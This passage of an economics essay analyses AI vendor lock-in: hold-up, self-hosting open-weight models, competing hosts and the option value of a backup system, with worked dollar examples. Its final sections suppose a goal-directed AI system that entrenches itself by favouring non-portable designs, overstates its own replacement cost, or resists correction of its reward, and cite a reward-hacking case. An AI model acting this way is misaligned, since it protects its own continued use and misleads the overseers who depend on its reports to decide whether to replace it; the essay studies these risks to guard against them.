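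The plant's owners can anticipate this, so they may build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport. In the formal models, the two sides always reach an efficient bargain in the end, so the only waste comes from investments that one side made differently, or not at all, because it expected to share the gains.

Suppose the insurer could spend a further $6m fitting its claims process to its supplier's model, and the result would be worth $9m but useless with any other model. Once the insurer has spent the money, the supplier can demand a share of the $9m. If they split it evenly, the insurer gets $4.5m for its $6m, so it doesn't invest, and the $3m gain is lost. An insurer that controlled the model would keep the whole $9m and go ahead. More generally, a company that keeps half the value stops investing when another dollar would add less than $2, while an owner continues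 until another dollar would add less than $1.

A contract can sometimes solve this. If the supplier paid $2m towards the project in advance, the insurer would make a net gain of $0.5m and the supplier $2.5m. But the contract would have to describe the investment precisely enough to be enforceable. Hart points out that a contract can specify where a power plant stands, but perhaps not whether its boiler suits one mine's coal. Similarly, the insurer could promise to connect a database, but not that its claims handlers will thoroughly learn how the model tends to behave.

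Ownership can also discourage improvements. A mine manager who becomes an employee needs permission to try out an idea, and the new owner can take part of the gain, so the manager has less reason to come up with ideas. Suppose the AI supplier could spend $3m on an improvement worth $7m to the insurer. An independent supplier would collect half, or $3.5m, and make the improvement. If the insurer owned the supplier and kept the whole gain, the supplier's staff would have no reason to make it. Ownership would then add $3m through the insurer's project and lose $4m from the supplier's.

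Downloading the weights is a milder remedy than buying the company. The developer keeps its own copy and its other customers, so it still has good reason to improve the model in general. But it earns nothing from a customer who runs the model for free, so it has little reason to fix a problem that only that customer has.

Developers protect some of their revenue through licences. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) says the French company Mistral lets organizations use its largest model internally for free, but companies that sell access to hosted models need a separate licence. Amazon has a similar rule for Ergo, which it released on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), hosts need Amazon's agreement if their group's revenue exceeds $20m in any 12 months. The insurer could use either model for its own claims without paying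 a licence fee.

### What the weights settle and what they leave

Holding the weights protects a customer from several decisions that a supplier could otherwise make alone.

| Event | If the customer rents a closed model | If the customer holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier raises its price | It pays or leaves | It has no access fee to pay |
| The supplier withdraws the model | It moves by the supplier's deadline | It keeps running the model |
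| The supplier changes the model unannounced | It may notice only when answers change | Nothing changes until it installs a new version |
| The supplier changes the usage terms | It complies or leaves | It follows the licence it already has |
| A much better model appears | It pays the full cost of moving | It pays the full cost of moving |

A customer in the Pentagon's position could run the model without asking permission for each task, but Ergo's licence comes with an acceptable use policy, so some uses might still breach its terms. Whether owning a goal-directed system gives the customer actual control over it is a separate question.

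A downloaded model can quickly fall behind newer ones. Amazon (2026) tested closed models on a private set of software tasks drawn from its own businesses. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.3% of them, while Opus 4.8, from the previous generation, completed 40.8%. Mistral reports that three weeks of further training raised its own model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 28% to 41%. A customer who holds the weights can choose when to upgrade, but still has to redo the version-specific work. According to KIberblick, Mistral also plans to strengthen its model's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, and self-hosting customers will get the stronger safeguards only if they install a new version.

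The hardware is expensive too. KIberblick reports that the standard version of Mistral Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Amazon's Ergo works with the usual software for running open models, but it is optimized for Amazon's own chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as saying that it is unclear how easy Ergo will initially be to run elsewhere.

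A company that runs a model in-house also depends on the people who maintain it. Hart notes that buying a coal mine achieves little if its manager is indispensable, because the manager can demand a huge pay rise instead. An insurer with only one engineer who understands its AI servers has the same problem, so it should budget for at least two.

### When self-hosting pays

Suppose the insurer could choose again, before adapting to any system. It can rent a closed model for $4m a year, or run an equally good open-weight model for $4.5m a year, including hardware, electricity and staff. Over four years, self-hosting costs $18m instead of $16m. The extra $2m works like an insurance premium against the $8m hold-up:

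break-even chance of a full hold-up = extra cost of self-hosting ÷ loss in a full hold-up = $2m ÷ $8m = 25%

Self-hosting pays only if a full hold-up is more than 25% likely. That threshold is sensitive to the running cost, which buyers can easily underestimate.

| Self-hosting cost per year | Extra cost over four years | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| $4.25m | $1m | 12.5% |
| $4.5m | $2m | 25% |
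| $5m | $4m | 50% |
| $6m | $8m | 100% |

A full hold-up means the supplier charges almost $6m in all four years. A supplier that worried about its reputation might take only half of what it could. The insurer would then need to think a hold-up more than 50% likely, which seems too pessimistic unless the supplier is short of money.

The calculation changes if the insurer has already adapted to a closed model, because it can't download that model and would have to spend $8m moving to a different one. Self-hosting would then cost $26m in total, while staying would cost $24m even in a full hold-up. Fear of hold-up alone would therefore never justify a move for this insurer. The time to consider self-hosting is before adapting, or when the insurer has to change models anyway.

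Other benefits can justify self-hosting even if no supplier would ever raise its price. If fear of hold-up would stop the insurer from starting the $6m project, self-hosting would restore that $3m gain for an extra $2m. Privacy may also matter. Gupta (2026) reports in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that businesses are accepting the higher cost of self-hosting Ergo to keep their data on their own systems. If keeping claimants' medical records in-house were worth $500,000 a year to the insurer, that alone would cover the extra cost.

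An organization that has adapted very little to its AI system gains less from ownership. According to VoxEU's summary of Hart's work, freedom to shop around is worth more than control when a relationship creates no value specific to it and the contract leaves nothing out. A firm that uses AI only to summarize meetings is close to this case and would gain little from buying servers.

### How far open models trail closed ones

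Few insurers would find an open model exactly as good as the closed one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months.

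The size of the gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

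Amazon's results for Ergo show a similar pattern. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Ergo scored 74.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%. On Amazon's private software tasks, Ergo scored only 65.4%, compared with 85.3% for Opus 5.5. The gap was widest on very long tasks, where Ergo scored 20.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%. But on AutomationBench-AA, an independently run test of professional work, Ergo scored 70.0 and Opus 5.5 scored 69.5. An insurer whose claims consist of short, routine steps might notice little difference between Ergo and Opus 5.5.

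A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when models improve this fast. KIberblick reports that on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in late October, Mistral Large 4 scored 26 and the best open models in the comparison scored 32, while the leading closed models scored 58 and 59. Developers' own figures also need checking. Mistral reports 41% for its model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Amazon measured 30.1% on the same test.

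China's Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer to the leaders on that test, with 63.3% in Amazon's table against 65.2% for Opus 5.5 and 46.2% for Ergo. But The Rundown AI notes that possible American restrictions on Chinese AI companies make such models a less certain choice.

The price gap is larger than the capability gap on many tasks. Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens when Amazon hosts it, and Mistral charges $0.70 and $2.10 for Large 4. Prices per token can mislead, because some models use many more tokens than others for the same work. On Amazon's software tasks, Ergo averaged $1.41 per task, about a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5.

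The Rundown AI recommends comparing the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review. If Opus 5.5 costs about $14.10 per task, and someone has to put right every task that either model fails, the two cost the same when:

cost of putting right a failure = ($14.10 − $1.41) ÷ (0.853 − 0.654) ≈ $64

Ergo is cheaper than Opus 5.5 only if a failure costs less than $64 to fix. A programmer can easily spend an hour on a failed task, which may help explain why closed models still handled most of OpenRouter's traffic at the end of 2025. The insurer would need its own failure rates, because rates on software tasks are a poor guide to rates on claims.

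### Renting the same model from competing hosts

The insurer doesn't have to run an open-weight model itself. It can pay a company to host the model and move to another host if the first raises its price. The insurer would still depend on the model, but no single company could exploit that dependence.

Economists have studied a similar arrangement, called second sourcing, in which a company licenses rivals to make its product. *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (Shepard, 1987) models buyers who can agree a price with a supplier but can't write quality into the contract. A sole supplier can't credibly promise good quality, but competing suppliers have to deliver it to keep their customers. Licensing the product to rivals can therefore attract enough extra demand to be worthwhile, even if it raises the industry's costs. AI customers have the same difficulty with technical support,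 because a contract can't easily ensure that the support is helpful.

In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, Farrell and Gallini (1988) argue that the only supplier of a new product can't convincingly promise to keep prices low after customers have paid to set it up. If setup costs are large and customers foresee the risk of higher prices, the supplier can earn more by committing itself to future competition.

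For example, suppose an AI system would be worth $30m to the insurer over four years. Adaptation costs $10m and fees come to $16m, so the insurer would gain $4m. If it expects the supplier to extract another $8m through hold-up, it expects to lose $4m and refuses to sign. If the supplier lets other companies host the model, it gives up the $8m, but the insurer signs.

Releasing a model's weights is a strong commitment to anyone who can run them, because the developer can't take back a downloaded copy. It is a weaker commitment to competition between hosts if they need the developer's permission, as they do under Mistral's licence. Buyers who plan to rely on that competition should first check whether several hosts already have permission and how long it lasts.

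Suppose two hosts each offer an open-weight model for $4m a year, and testing and approving the second would cost the insurer $500,000. The first host can charge up to $4.125m a year ($4m + $0.5m ÷ 4) before the insurer would save money by moving, if the cost of switching is spread over four years.

| Choice | Cost over four years at today's prices | Most a supplier could add |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a closed model | $16m | $8m |
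| Run an open-weight model | $18m | No access fee to raise |
| Rent an open-weight model from competing hosts | $16m | $0.5m |

If the insurer put the chance of a full hold-up at 25%, it would expect the closed model to cost $18m. Renting the open model from competing hosts would cost $16.5m at most, so renting would be the better choice unless the open model's extra mistakes cost more than $1.5m over the four years. Even if all but one of the hosts shut down, the remaining host couldn't charge much more than $4.5m a year for long, because the insurer could run the same weights itself.

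The hosts aren't perfect substitutes, though. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured services that offered open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. DeepSeek's most popular models had 23 hosts each. Listed prices for popular models were mostly within 5% of the developer's own, but speed, reliability and the amount of text a model could handle at once varied much more. The share of slow responses was under 0.3% at some hosts and nearly 5% at others.

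Differences between hosts could slow the insurer's move. On average, about 12 of the 18 hosts tested supported a given model through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, but fewer than four did so through one compatible with Anthropic's. Software written for an Anthropic-compatible interface therefore has far fewer hosts to choose from. Some hosts also reported failed requests as successful and returned an empty answer. A claims system that didn't check for this could record a claim as processed when it hadn't been.

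Li and colleagues also warn that two hosts may use the same name for slightly different models. A host can compress a model to save money, add its own safety rules or alter the instructions it receives. The insurer should therefore run its test set on the second host before it needs to move. It should repeat the test from time to time because a host's performance changes.

Choosing among hosts can save money. For one Qwen model, Li and colleagues calculate that sending about 1.5 million requests through a routing service cost 37.8% less than the official price. Most listed prices were close to the official ones, so the saving probably came from a few unusually cheap hosts. The calculation doesn't show that the answers were equally good, and several of the researchers work for the company that runs the routing service.

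### Building software in-house with AI

AI agents have also made it cheaper for the insurer to write the software around a model instead of buying a finished claims product. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* argues that this changes the decision less than it seems, because running, maintaining and updating software usually accounts for 60–80% of its lifetime cost. Cutting the initial development cost by three-quarters would therefore save only 15–30% of the total.

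That rule of thumb comes from books published between 1980 and 2002. Agents now do maintenance as well, so the saving is probably larger, but people still have to check the software, secure it and decide how it should change. Software vendors can use the same agents to improve their products or lower their prices.

The paper recommends that firms build simple internal tools and the custom software that sets them apart, and usually buy regulated software and core systems. The insurer might build its own dashboard for tracking claims and keep buying the database that holds its policies. The insurer would be responsible if software it wrote wrongly rejected claims, since suppliers of AI coding tools disclaim liability for what the tools produce. The paper's recommendations are based on theory and on what agents could do in early 2026, so more software is probably worth building now.

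A firm that builds with a rented model shows the model's supplier its code and business rules. Self-hosting avoids this but usually means using a weaker model, and agents could make it cheaper. Suppose the insurer's self-hosting cost of $4.5m a year includes $1m for engineers, and agents cut that $1m by $300,000. If the supplier's fee stays at $4m a year, self-hosting would cost only $0.8m more than renting over four years. Using AI for the move would also cut the cost of replacing the model from $8m to $6.5m, as estimated earlier, so the insurer would have less to lose in a hold-up. Self-hosting would then pay if a full hold-up were more than about 12% likely ($0.8m ÷ $6.5m), instead of 25%.

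## Valuing the ability to replace an AI system

An insurer that rents a closed model could prepare to leave it by spending $0.5m a year to keep a second system connected, approved and tested on its own claims. It wouldn't switch in most years, so whether the money is wasted depends on what the right to switch is worth. That right is a real option, a term that *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) traces to a 1977 paper by Myers.

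### Why a choice that can wait is worth more

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. It costs $800 to build, and the owner can't get that money back. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

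A firm that builds now expects income worth $1,100 in today's money, so it gains $300. If it waits a year, it can build only if the price has risen. The factory would then be worth $1,650:

expected gain from waiting = 0.5 × ($1,650 − $800) ÷ 1.1 ≈ $386

Being able to wait is therefore worth $86. Under the usual rule, which is to invest whenever the expected income exceeds the cost, the firm would build at once. That rule leaves out the value of being able to wait, which the firm gives up by building.

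Waiting also means missing the first year's $100 sale, so the firm would do better to build now if the factory cost less than $642. Greater uncertainty favours waiting. If the price could move to $175 or $25, building now would still gain $300 on average, but waiting would gain about $511, because the firm would earn more if the price rose and still not build if it fell.

Environmental economists had found a similar effect in the 1970s. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners make irreversible choices too often if they replace the forests' uncertain future value with its average and compare that with the value of the road. The average leaves out the chance that planners will learn more about a forest while the trees are still standing. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental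 Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached the same conclusion about developing land. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, stress that even a planner who doesn't fear risk and cares only about the average result should pay something for flexibility.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the investment version of the theory in a 1994 book. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that their option value was the same as the environmental one, but later conceded that the two are equal only in special cases. The widget factory shows the difference. A firm that had to commit today to building next year, whatever the price, would gain $273, compared with $386 if it could learn the price before deciding. Learning the price first is worth about $114, but the whole right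 to wait is worth only $86 because the delay costs about $27.

Both versions depend on learning. As OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out, delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the uncertainty.

### What the second system is worth to the insurer

Suppose the $0.5m keeps the second system ready for one year and cuts the cost of switching to it from $8m to $2m. During that year, the insurer will find out how the second system compares with its present one. There is a 30% chance that it proves worth $10m more over the remaining years, a 30% chance that it proves worth $5m more, and a 40% chance that it proves worth nothing more. Without discounting:

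right to switch for $2m = 0.3 × ($10m − $2m) + 0.3 × ($5m − $2m) = $3.3m

right to switch for $8m = 0.3 × ($10m − $8m) = $0.6m

If switching costs $8m, the insurer ignores the $5m improvement. The spending therefore buys $2.7m of extra value for $0.5m.

Now suppose the two possible gains are $15m and zero instead of $10m and $5m. The average gain is still $4.5m, but the outcome is more uncertain.

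| | Gains of $10m or $5m | Gains of $15m or zero |
|---|---|---|
| Right to switch for $2m | $3.3m | $3.9m |
| Right to switch for $8m | $0.6m | $2.1m |
| What the $0.5m buys | $2.7m | $1.8m |

The right to switch is worth more in the uncertain case, whatever the switching cost, because the insurer takes the large gain and loses nothing when there is no gain. But making the switch cheaper is worth less in that case. In both cases there is a 30% chance that the insurer would have switched even at $8m, and being ready then saves it $6m, which is worth $1.8m on average. With gains of $10m or $5m, being ready also makes the $5m improvement worth having, which adds $0.9m. With gains of $15m or zero, being ready adds nothing beyond the $1.8m, because there is no smaller improvement for it to make worthwhile.

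Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect. If both gains were $2m, switching would not pay even at the lower cost, so the spending would yield no benefit. If they were $4m and zero, it would yield a benefit of $0.6m. Before paying to make switching cheaper, the insurer should therefore ask how likely it is to find an improvement that is worth switching for at the lower cost but not at the higher one.

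Some of the value comes from testing. If the insurer could switch for $2m but couldn't tell how good the second system was, it would switch on the strength of the $4.5m average gain and come out $2.5m ahead on average. Testing the system first is worth another $0.8m in the original case and $1.4m in the more uncertain one. The insurer loses this extra value if it connects a second system but never tries it on real claims.

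The $2.7m also leaves out the effect on the present supplier. If the fee came up for negotiation while the insurer was ready to switch, and the second system was equally good at $4m a year, the highest fee worth paying would be $4.5m a year ($4m + $2m ÷ 4) instead of $6m. The insurer could benefit without switching, provided the supplier knew about the second system.

### Margrabe's formula

A list of three outcomes is crude, because the second system could turn out better by any amount. Margrabe, in *The Value of an Option to Exchange One Asset for Another*, derived a formula for assets whose values move continuously. Carr (1988), in *The Valuation of Sequential Exchange Opportunities*, states it as follows, with minor changes of notation:

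value of the right to exchange = V × N(d₁) − D × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(V ÷ D) + σ²T ÷ 2] ÷ (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

σ² = σᵥ² + σ_d² − 2ρσᵥσ_d

- V is today's value of the asset the owner would receive, and D is today's value of the asset the owner would give up.
- T is the number of years until the exchange date.
- σᵥ and σ_d are the volatilities of V and D, meaning the standard deviations of their yearly percentage changes.
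- ρ is the correlation between those changes. It runs from −1, when the two values always move in opposite directions, to 1, when they always move together.
- σ is the volatility of the ratio V ÷ D.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- N(x) is the chance that a number drawn from a standard bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, is below x.

The first term is the value of what the owner receives, and the second is the value of what the owner gives up. Both terms cover only the cases in which the exchange goes ahead.

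Suppose each system is worth $20m to the insurer, switching is free and the decision is a year away. Each value has a volatility of 30%, a level that Pindyck thinks many projects exceed. If the correlation between the two values is 0.5, σ is also 30%, d₁ is 0.15 and d₂ is −0.15. The right to switch is then worth about $2.4m, even though the two systems are worth the same today.

If the correlation were 0.9, the right would be worth only about $1.1m. The two systems would usually perform well or badly together, so the insurer would seldom gain much by exchanging one for the other. A backup that runs on the same model as the main system is therefore a poor choice, even if a different company sells it.

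The formula has no separate term for a switching cost, but the insurer could roughly account for it by adding it to D, the value of what it gives up. With σ still at 30%, the right to switch would be worth about $1.63m with a $2m switching cost and $0.46m with an $8m one, so being ready to switch would be worth about $1.17m. This is less than half of the earlier $2.7m, mostly because this example assumes the two systems are equally good today, whereas the earlier one gave the second system an average advantage of $4.5m.

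The precision is misleading because the formula was made for traded assets. In Carr's derivation, an investor combines the option with holdings in both assets to form a portfolio that costs nothing and carries no risk. The portfolio must then earn nothing, which determines the option's price. The derivation assumes trading without costs, constant volatilities and correlation, and assets that pay nothing before the exchange date. Nobody trades shares in the insurer's claims system, and a better system would start saving money on its first day of use. Pindyck notes that if no traded asset moves with the project, theory gives the correct discount rate only under restrictive assumptions about preferences.

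The insurer is probably better off with the three outcomes. They are as much a guess as the 30% volatility, but a claims manager can look at them and say which one seems wrong.

### How these estimates go wrong

The insurer has no record from which to calculate a 30% chance of a $10m improvement. Models on OpenRouter turn over rapidly, which suggests that better ones will arrive but doesn't show what they would be worth to this insurer. The insurer can instead work out how low the chances could go before the spending stopped paying for itself. If it reduced both 30% chances equally, that point would be about 5.6% (30% × $0.5m ÷ $2.7m), so managers who disagree about whether the chances are 10% or 40% can still agree to spend the money.

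The cost estimates are uncertain too, but errors in them may matter less than one would expect. If both switching costs were 1.8 times their estimates, the average for past IT projects, the spending would still yield about $2.3m.

Studies of environmental decisions differ on how large option values are. The OECD describes research on tropical forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than estimating the ordinary values correctly. For the insurer, this would mean first measuring how much a rival could save on its claims. By contrast, a survey about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, found that people wanted a discount of more than 75% of what they would pay on average to commit now instead of waiting a year to learn more, though it had only 158 respondents.

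An option can also lapse without anybody noticing. The supplier may replace the version that the insurer tested in January, the engineer who connected it may leave, and claims handlers may forget how to use it. The insurer would then discover during an emergency that switching still cost $8m. Paying for the second system makes sense only if there is at least a 19% chance that it will be ready when needed ($0.5m ÷ $2.7m). I would not assume even that chance for a backup that nobody has used for a year.

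The insurer could send one claim in fifty through the second system every week to keep staff in practice and reveal faults early. It should also decide each year whether to spend the $0.5m again. Carr shows how to value options of this kind, in which one payment buys the right to make a later exchange. All of these calculations assume that the switching cost depends only on what people do, which may be false if an AI system can influence that cost.

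Managers may also fail to use the option to switch. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that Canadian copper mines' decisions to add capacity fitted the theory well in size and timing. But copper has a public price, and a claims manager has no equivalent figure. A manager may also expect more blame for a failed switch than for a missed improvement. If the insurer's managers refused to switch for a net gain of less than $5m, they would ignore the $5m improvement, and the spending would yield $2.4m. If they switched only in an emergency, it would yield none of the gains counted here. The insurer can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on the test results and price at which it will switch.

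Some delay is sensible, however, because switching to one rival uses up the chance to wait for a better one. Pindyck gives a rule for an opportunity that never expires:

gain at which to act = cost × β ÷ (β − 1)

β = ½ − (r − δ) ÷ σ² + √{[(r − δ) ÷ σ² − ½]² + 2r ÷ σ²}

Here r is the interest rate, σ is the volatility of the gain, and δ is the share of the gain lost for each year of waiting. If r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the gain is twice the cost. If δ is 8% instead, it should act when the gain is about 1.4 times the cost. With four years left, the insurer loses roughly a quarter of the gain for each year it waits, so it has much less reason to wait for a gain well above the cost.

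### When commitment is better

Keeping a second system ready can cost far more than $0.5m if it stops the insurer from making full use of the first. The earlier project would cost $6m, be worth $9m and work with only one supplier's model. Suppose the insurer can't both build it and keep its work portable, and the supplier guarantees its terms. Staying portable would then mean giving up the project's whole $3m gain. If the insurer built the project instead, switching afterwards would cost $8m and also destroy the project's $9m value, so even a rival system worth $15m more wouldn't justify the switch.

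| Choice | Gains of $10m or $5m | Gains of $15m or zero |
|---|---|---|
| Do neither | $0.6m | $2.1m |
| Keep the second system ready | $2.8m | $3.4m |
| Commit and build the project | $3.0m | $3.0m |

These figures are net of the $0.5m. Commitment is the better choice in the first case and the worse one in the more uncertain case, but both margins are small enough that a modest error in the probabilities could reverse the result. The insurer would therefore need to examine the $9m closely before deciding.

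A supplier can also offer a discount in return for commitment. If there were no such project, an insurer that signed an exclusive four-year contract would give up the $2.8m it could expect to gain from keeping the second system ready. It should therefore sign only if the discount is more than $0.7m a year and the contract protects it against changes in the other terms.

Commitment is also the better choice when waiting would teach the buyer little or when delay is expensive. Pindyck notes that a firm may have to invest quickly to get ahead of competitors. An insurer that spent a year comparing systems while its competitors settled claims in half the time could lose more from departing customers than it gained from the comparison. A firm that could leave its supplier next month at almost no cost can also commit today without a backup.

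Acting early can sometimes keep more options open than waiting. Fisher and Hanemann discuss lakes where pollution can drive out trout that don't return even when the water improves. Controlling the pollution early keeps both choices open, since a government can allow it again later. The insurer faces something similar if its last experienced claims handlers are about to retire. It should record what they know now, even if it has decided to commit to one supplier, because it can't ask them after they have gone.

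## Checking the theory's assumptions when the AI system has goals

The insurer's calculations so far assume that its AI system is an inert asset and that people decide how much to build around it and what leaving would cost. Williamson quotes Herbert Simon's remark that nothing shapes research more than the researcher's view of the human beings under study. Assumptions about the asset get much less attention and mostly go unstated.

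A goal-directed system could violate several of these unstated assumptions if it steers towards its own continued use. Whether any present system does this is an empirical question. In the table, a system's "interests" are only the outcomes it steers towards.

| Assumption | Result that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Only the buyer and the supplier act opportunistically | A good enough contract between them prevents hold-up |
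| Technology and the two parties' choices determine specificity | A buyer can limit its dependence by choosing portable designs |
| Ownership brings control | Bringing the asset in-house ends the hold-up |
| The buyer's estimate of its switching cost doesn't come from the asset | The buyer leaves when a rival's advantage exceeds the true cost |
| The switching cost doesn't react to plans to leave | Keeping a second system ready has a predictable value |
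| The supplier's interests and the AI system's coincide | An agreement with the supplier also settles how the system behaves |

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

A system could have goals that nobody intended. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares training an AI system with hiring a worker. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the developer writes a reward function that scores the system's possible actions in each situation, and the system learns to score highly. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. It learned to score well by circling the targets that earned points, without finishing the race.

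They argue that such gaps are routine, for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. Designers can't think of every situation, describing more of them takes effort, and nobody yet knows how to teach some goals. Designers may also release a system with a rough reward and plan to improve it later, as firms sign a rough contract and plan to renegotiate.

Courts and customs fill many of the gaps in human contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who earns a fee for each box carried across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A worker who broke it could have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

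Portability could be overlooked in the same way as the vase. Suppose the supplier trained the insurer's system to settle as many claims correctly per hour as possible, and nobody scored how easily another system could take over. The system might then give up a lot of portability for a little speed. The insurer could therefore become more dependent on the system even if it has no tendency to keep itself in use. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a related result from economics, that strong rewards for what is easy to measure draw effort away from what isn't, which is an argument for paying teachers a fixed salary instead of paying them by their pupils' test scores.

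"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2018) calls a system "weakly strategic" if it pursues a reward that differs from what people want. A "strongly strategic" system could also manipulate people, or alter its own hardware or reward function, to achieve its goals. The paper describes its ideas about strongly strategic systems as more speculative, because nobody knew in 2018 whether or how such systems would develop.

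### Hold-up by the system itself

Hold-up usually comes from the supplier, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a case in which it comes from the AI system itself. People discover that the system's original reward was wrong and try to change it, but the change would make the system score worse on its current reward. A human worker might accept new terms in return for money, with the old contract as the starting point for bargaining. A strongly strategic AI system might likewise have to be "bought out", and it would have an incentive to make the change harder before people attempt it.

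Designing a system to treat its reward as a rough guess about what people want might reduce the problem, because the system would then have a reason to let them correct it. The results behind this idea are mostly theoretical.

Other papers apply transaction-cost economics to AI without assuming that the system acts opportunistically. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) attributes most of the immediate cost of using agents to passing information between them and checking the results. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, treats AI programming tools as a source of uncertainty, because the same instruction can produce different code each time, and recommends detailed specifications as the remedy.

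These accounts are probably right about most everyday costs. But a specification that works on an erratic system might not work on one that pursues a goal. If the insurer required designs that other models could run, an erratic system would produce more of them. A system that aimed to stay in use might meet the requirement but leave out the explanations that a replacement would need.

A contract with the supplier is worth having in either case, because it limits what the supplier can charge and how suddenly it can withdraw the system. But the contract doesn't cover everyone or everything that can affect the cost of leaving.

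### How an $8m switching cost becomes $12m

Williamson treats asset specificity as something a buyer can choose. Klein and Wieczorek, writing about AI, trace it to the complex data that builds up in a firm's main systems. But AI agents now write many of the prompts, workflows and programs that tie a firm to a supplier, so some of the specificity comes from what the agents propose.

Suppose the insurer's system helps set up 80 new routines over the next four years, such as one for checking garage invoices. For each routine, it can propose either a portable design that any good model could run or one that relies on the system's own memory and habits. A portable design adds $12,500 to the cost of leaving, and the other kind adds $50,000.

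| | All 80 designs portable | No designs portable |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost today | $8m | $8m |
| Added over four years | $1m | $4m |
| Switching cost after four years | $9m | $12m |
| Net gain from moving to a rival worth $10m more | $1m | −$2m |
| Best decision | Move | Stay |

The growth to $9m comes from ordinary accumulation. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) call one part of it "rule debt" in *Redrawing the AI Map*. For example, a rule about when to pass a claim to a manager may move from the firm's official software into a prompt with no owner, test record or version history. Somebody eventually has to find all these rules and reconcile them with the firm's policy.

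Until the rival appears, staying looks rational for both insurers. When it appears, the insurer with portable designs moves. The other is right to refuse, since it would pay $12m to gain $10m. Its managers calculated correctly, but they had approved 80 designs that each added only $37,500 more than the alternative.

The system wouldn't have to propose the specific design every time:

switching cost after four years = $9m + ($37,500 × number of designs that aren't portable)

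Twenty-seven such designs out of 80 are enough to push the switching cost above $10m. A system that chose between the two kinds by tossing a coin would usually push it above $10m too, with an average of $10.5m. The insurer therefore can't infer a goal from the size of its switching cost.

Specific designs can also be better. If the insurer thinks it has a one-in-five chance of leaving, portability is worth $7,500 per routine (20% of $37,500), so it should accept a specific design whose extra benefit is worth more than that. A system that steered towards staying in use could propose specific designs whose extra benefit fell slightly short of $7,500, and a manager approving one routine at a time would have trouble noticing.

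The insurer's direct loss is modest. It forgoes the $1m it would have gained by moving, and even if a rival were so much better that the insurer moved anyway, it would pay only $3m extra. The supplier's position also improves, because it could raise its fees by almost $2m over the following four years and still keep the insurer, even with the rival available. If all the designs were portable, the supplier would have to cut its fees by more than $1m to keep the insurer.

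The rule for deciding when to leave still works with these figures. But the insurer can't assume that technology fixes the switching cost, or that its own choices alone determine it. It needs to set an overall limit on non-portable designs across its routines, because reviewing routines one by one won't reveal the total.

### Why self-hosting doesn't help

If the insurer ran the model in-house, it would get the same proposed designs because the weights would be the same, and moving to a different model would still cost $12m. Competing hosts wouldn't help either, because they all run the same model.

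*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* repeats the usual advice to bring highly specific work in-house. This makes sense when the risk comes from a supplier, but moving an AI system in-house doesn't remove a risk that comes from the system's own behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. Property-rights theory is about formal authority. An insurer that owns its system can order it to do anything, but if nobody on the staff still understands how claims move through the department, the insurer will mostly choose among the options the system describes.

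Close supervision is an imperfect remedy because it may weaken an agent's incentive to find or share information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent puts less effort into finding things out if the principal knows enough to overrule it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a strongly strategic AI system's incentive to share information could similarly depend on whether people would use that information to intervene.

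An insurer that owns the system can still do some things that a renter can't. It can freeze the version, test the system without the supplier's permission and train it further to propose portable designs. But before it can use training this way, the insurer has to notice that the system favours specific designs.

### When the system estimates its own replacement cost

In a few years, the obvious way to update the insurer's $8m estimate may be to ask the AI system, which will have the most complete record of the workflows. Suppose the true cost is $9m and the system reports $12m. The insurer turns down the rival worth $10m more and loses the $1m it would have gained by switching. It would lose the same amount if the system had filled its workflows with specific designs, but the system can exaggerate the cost without changing any workflows.

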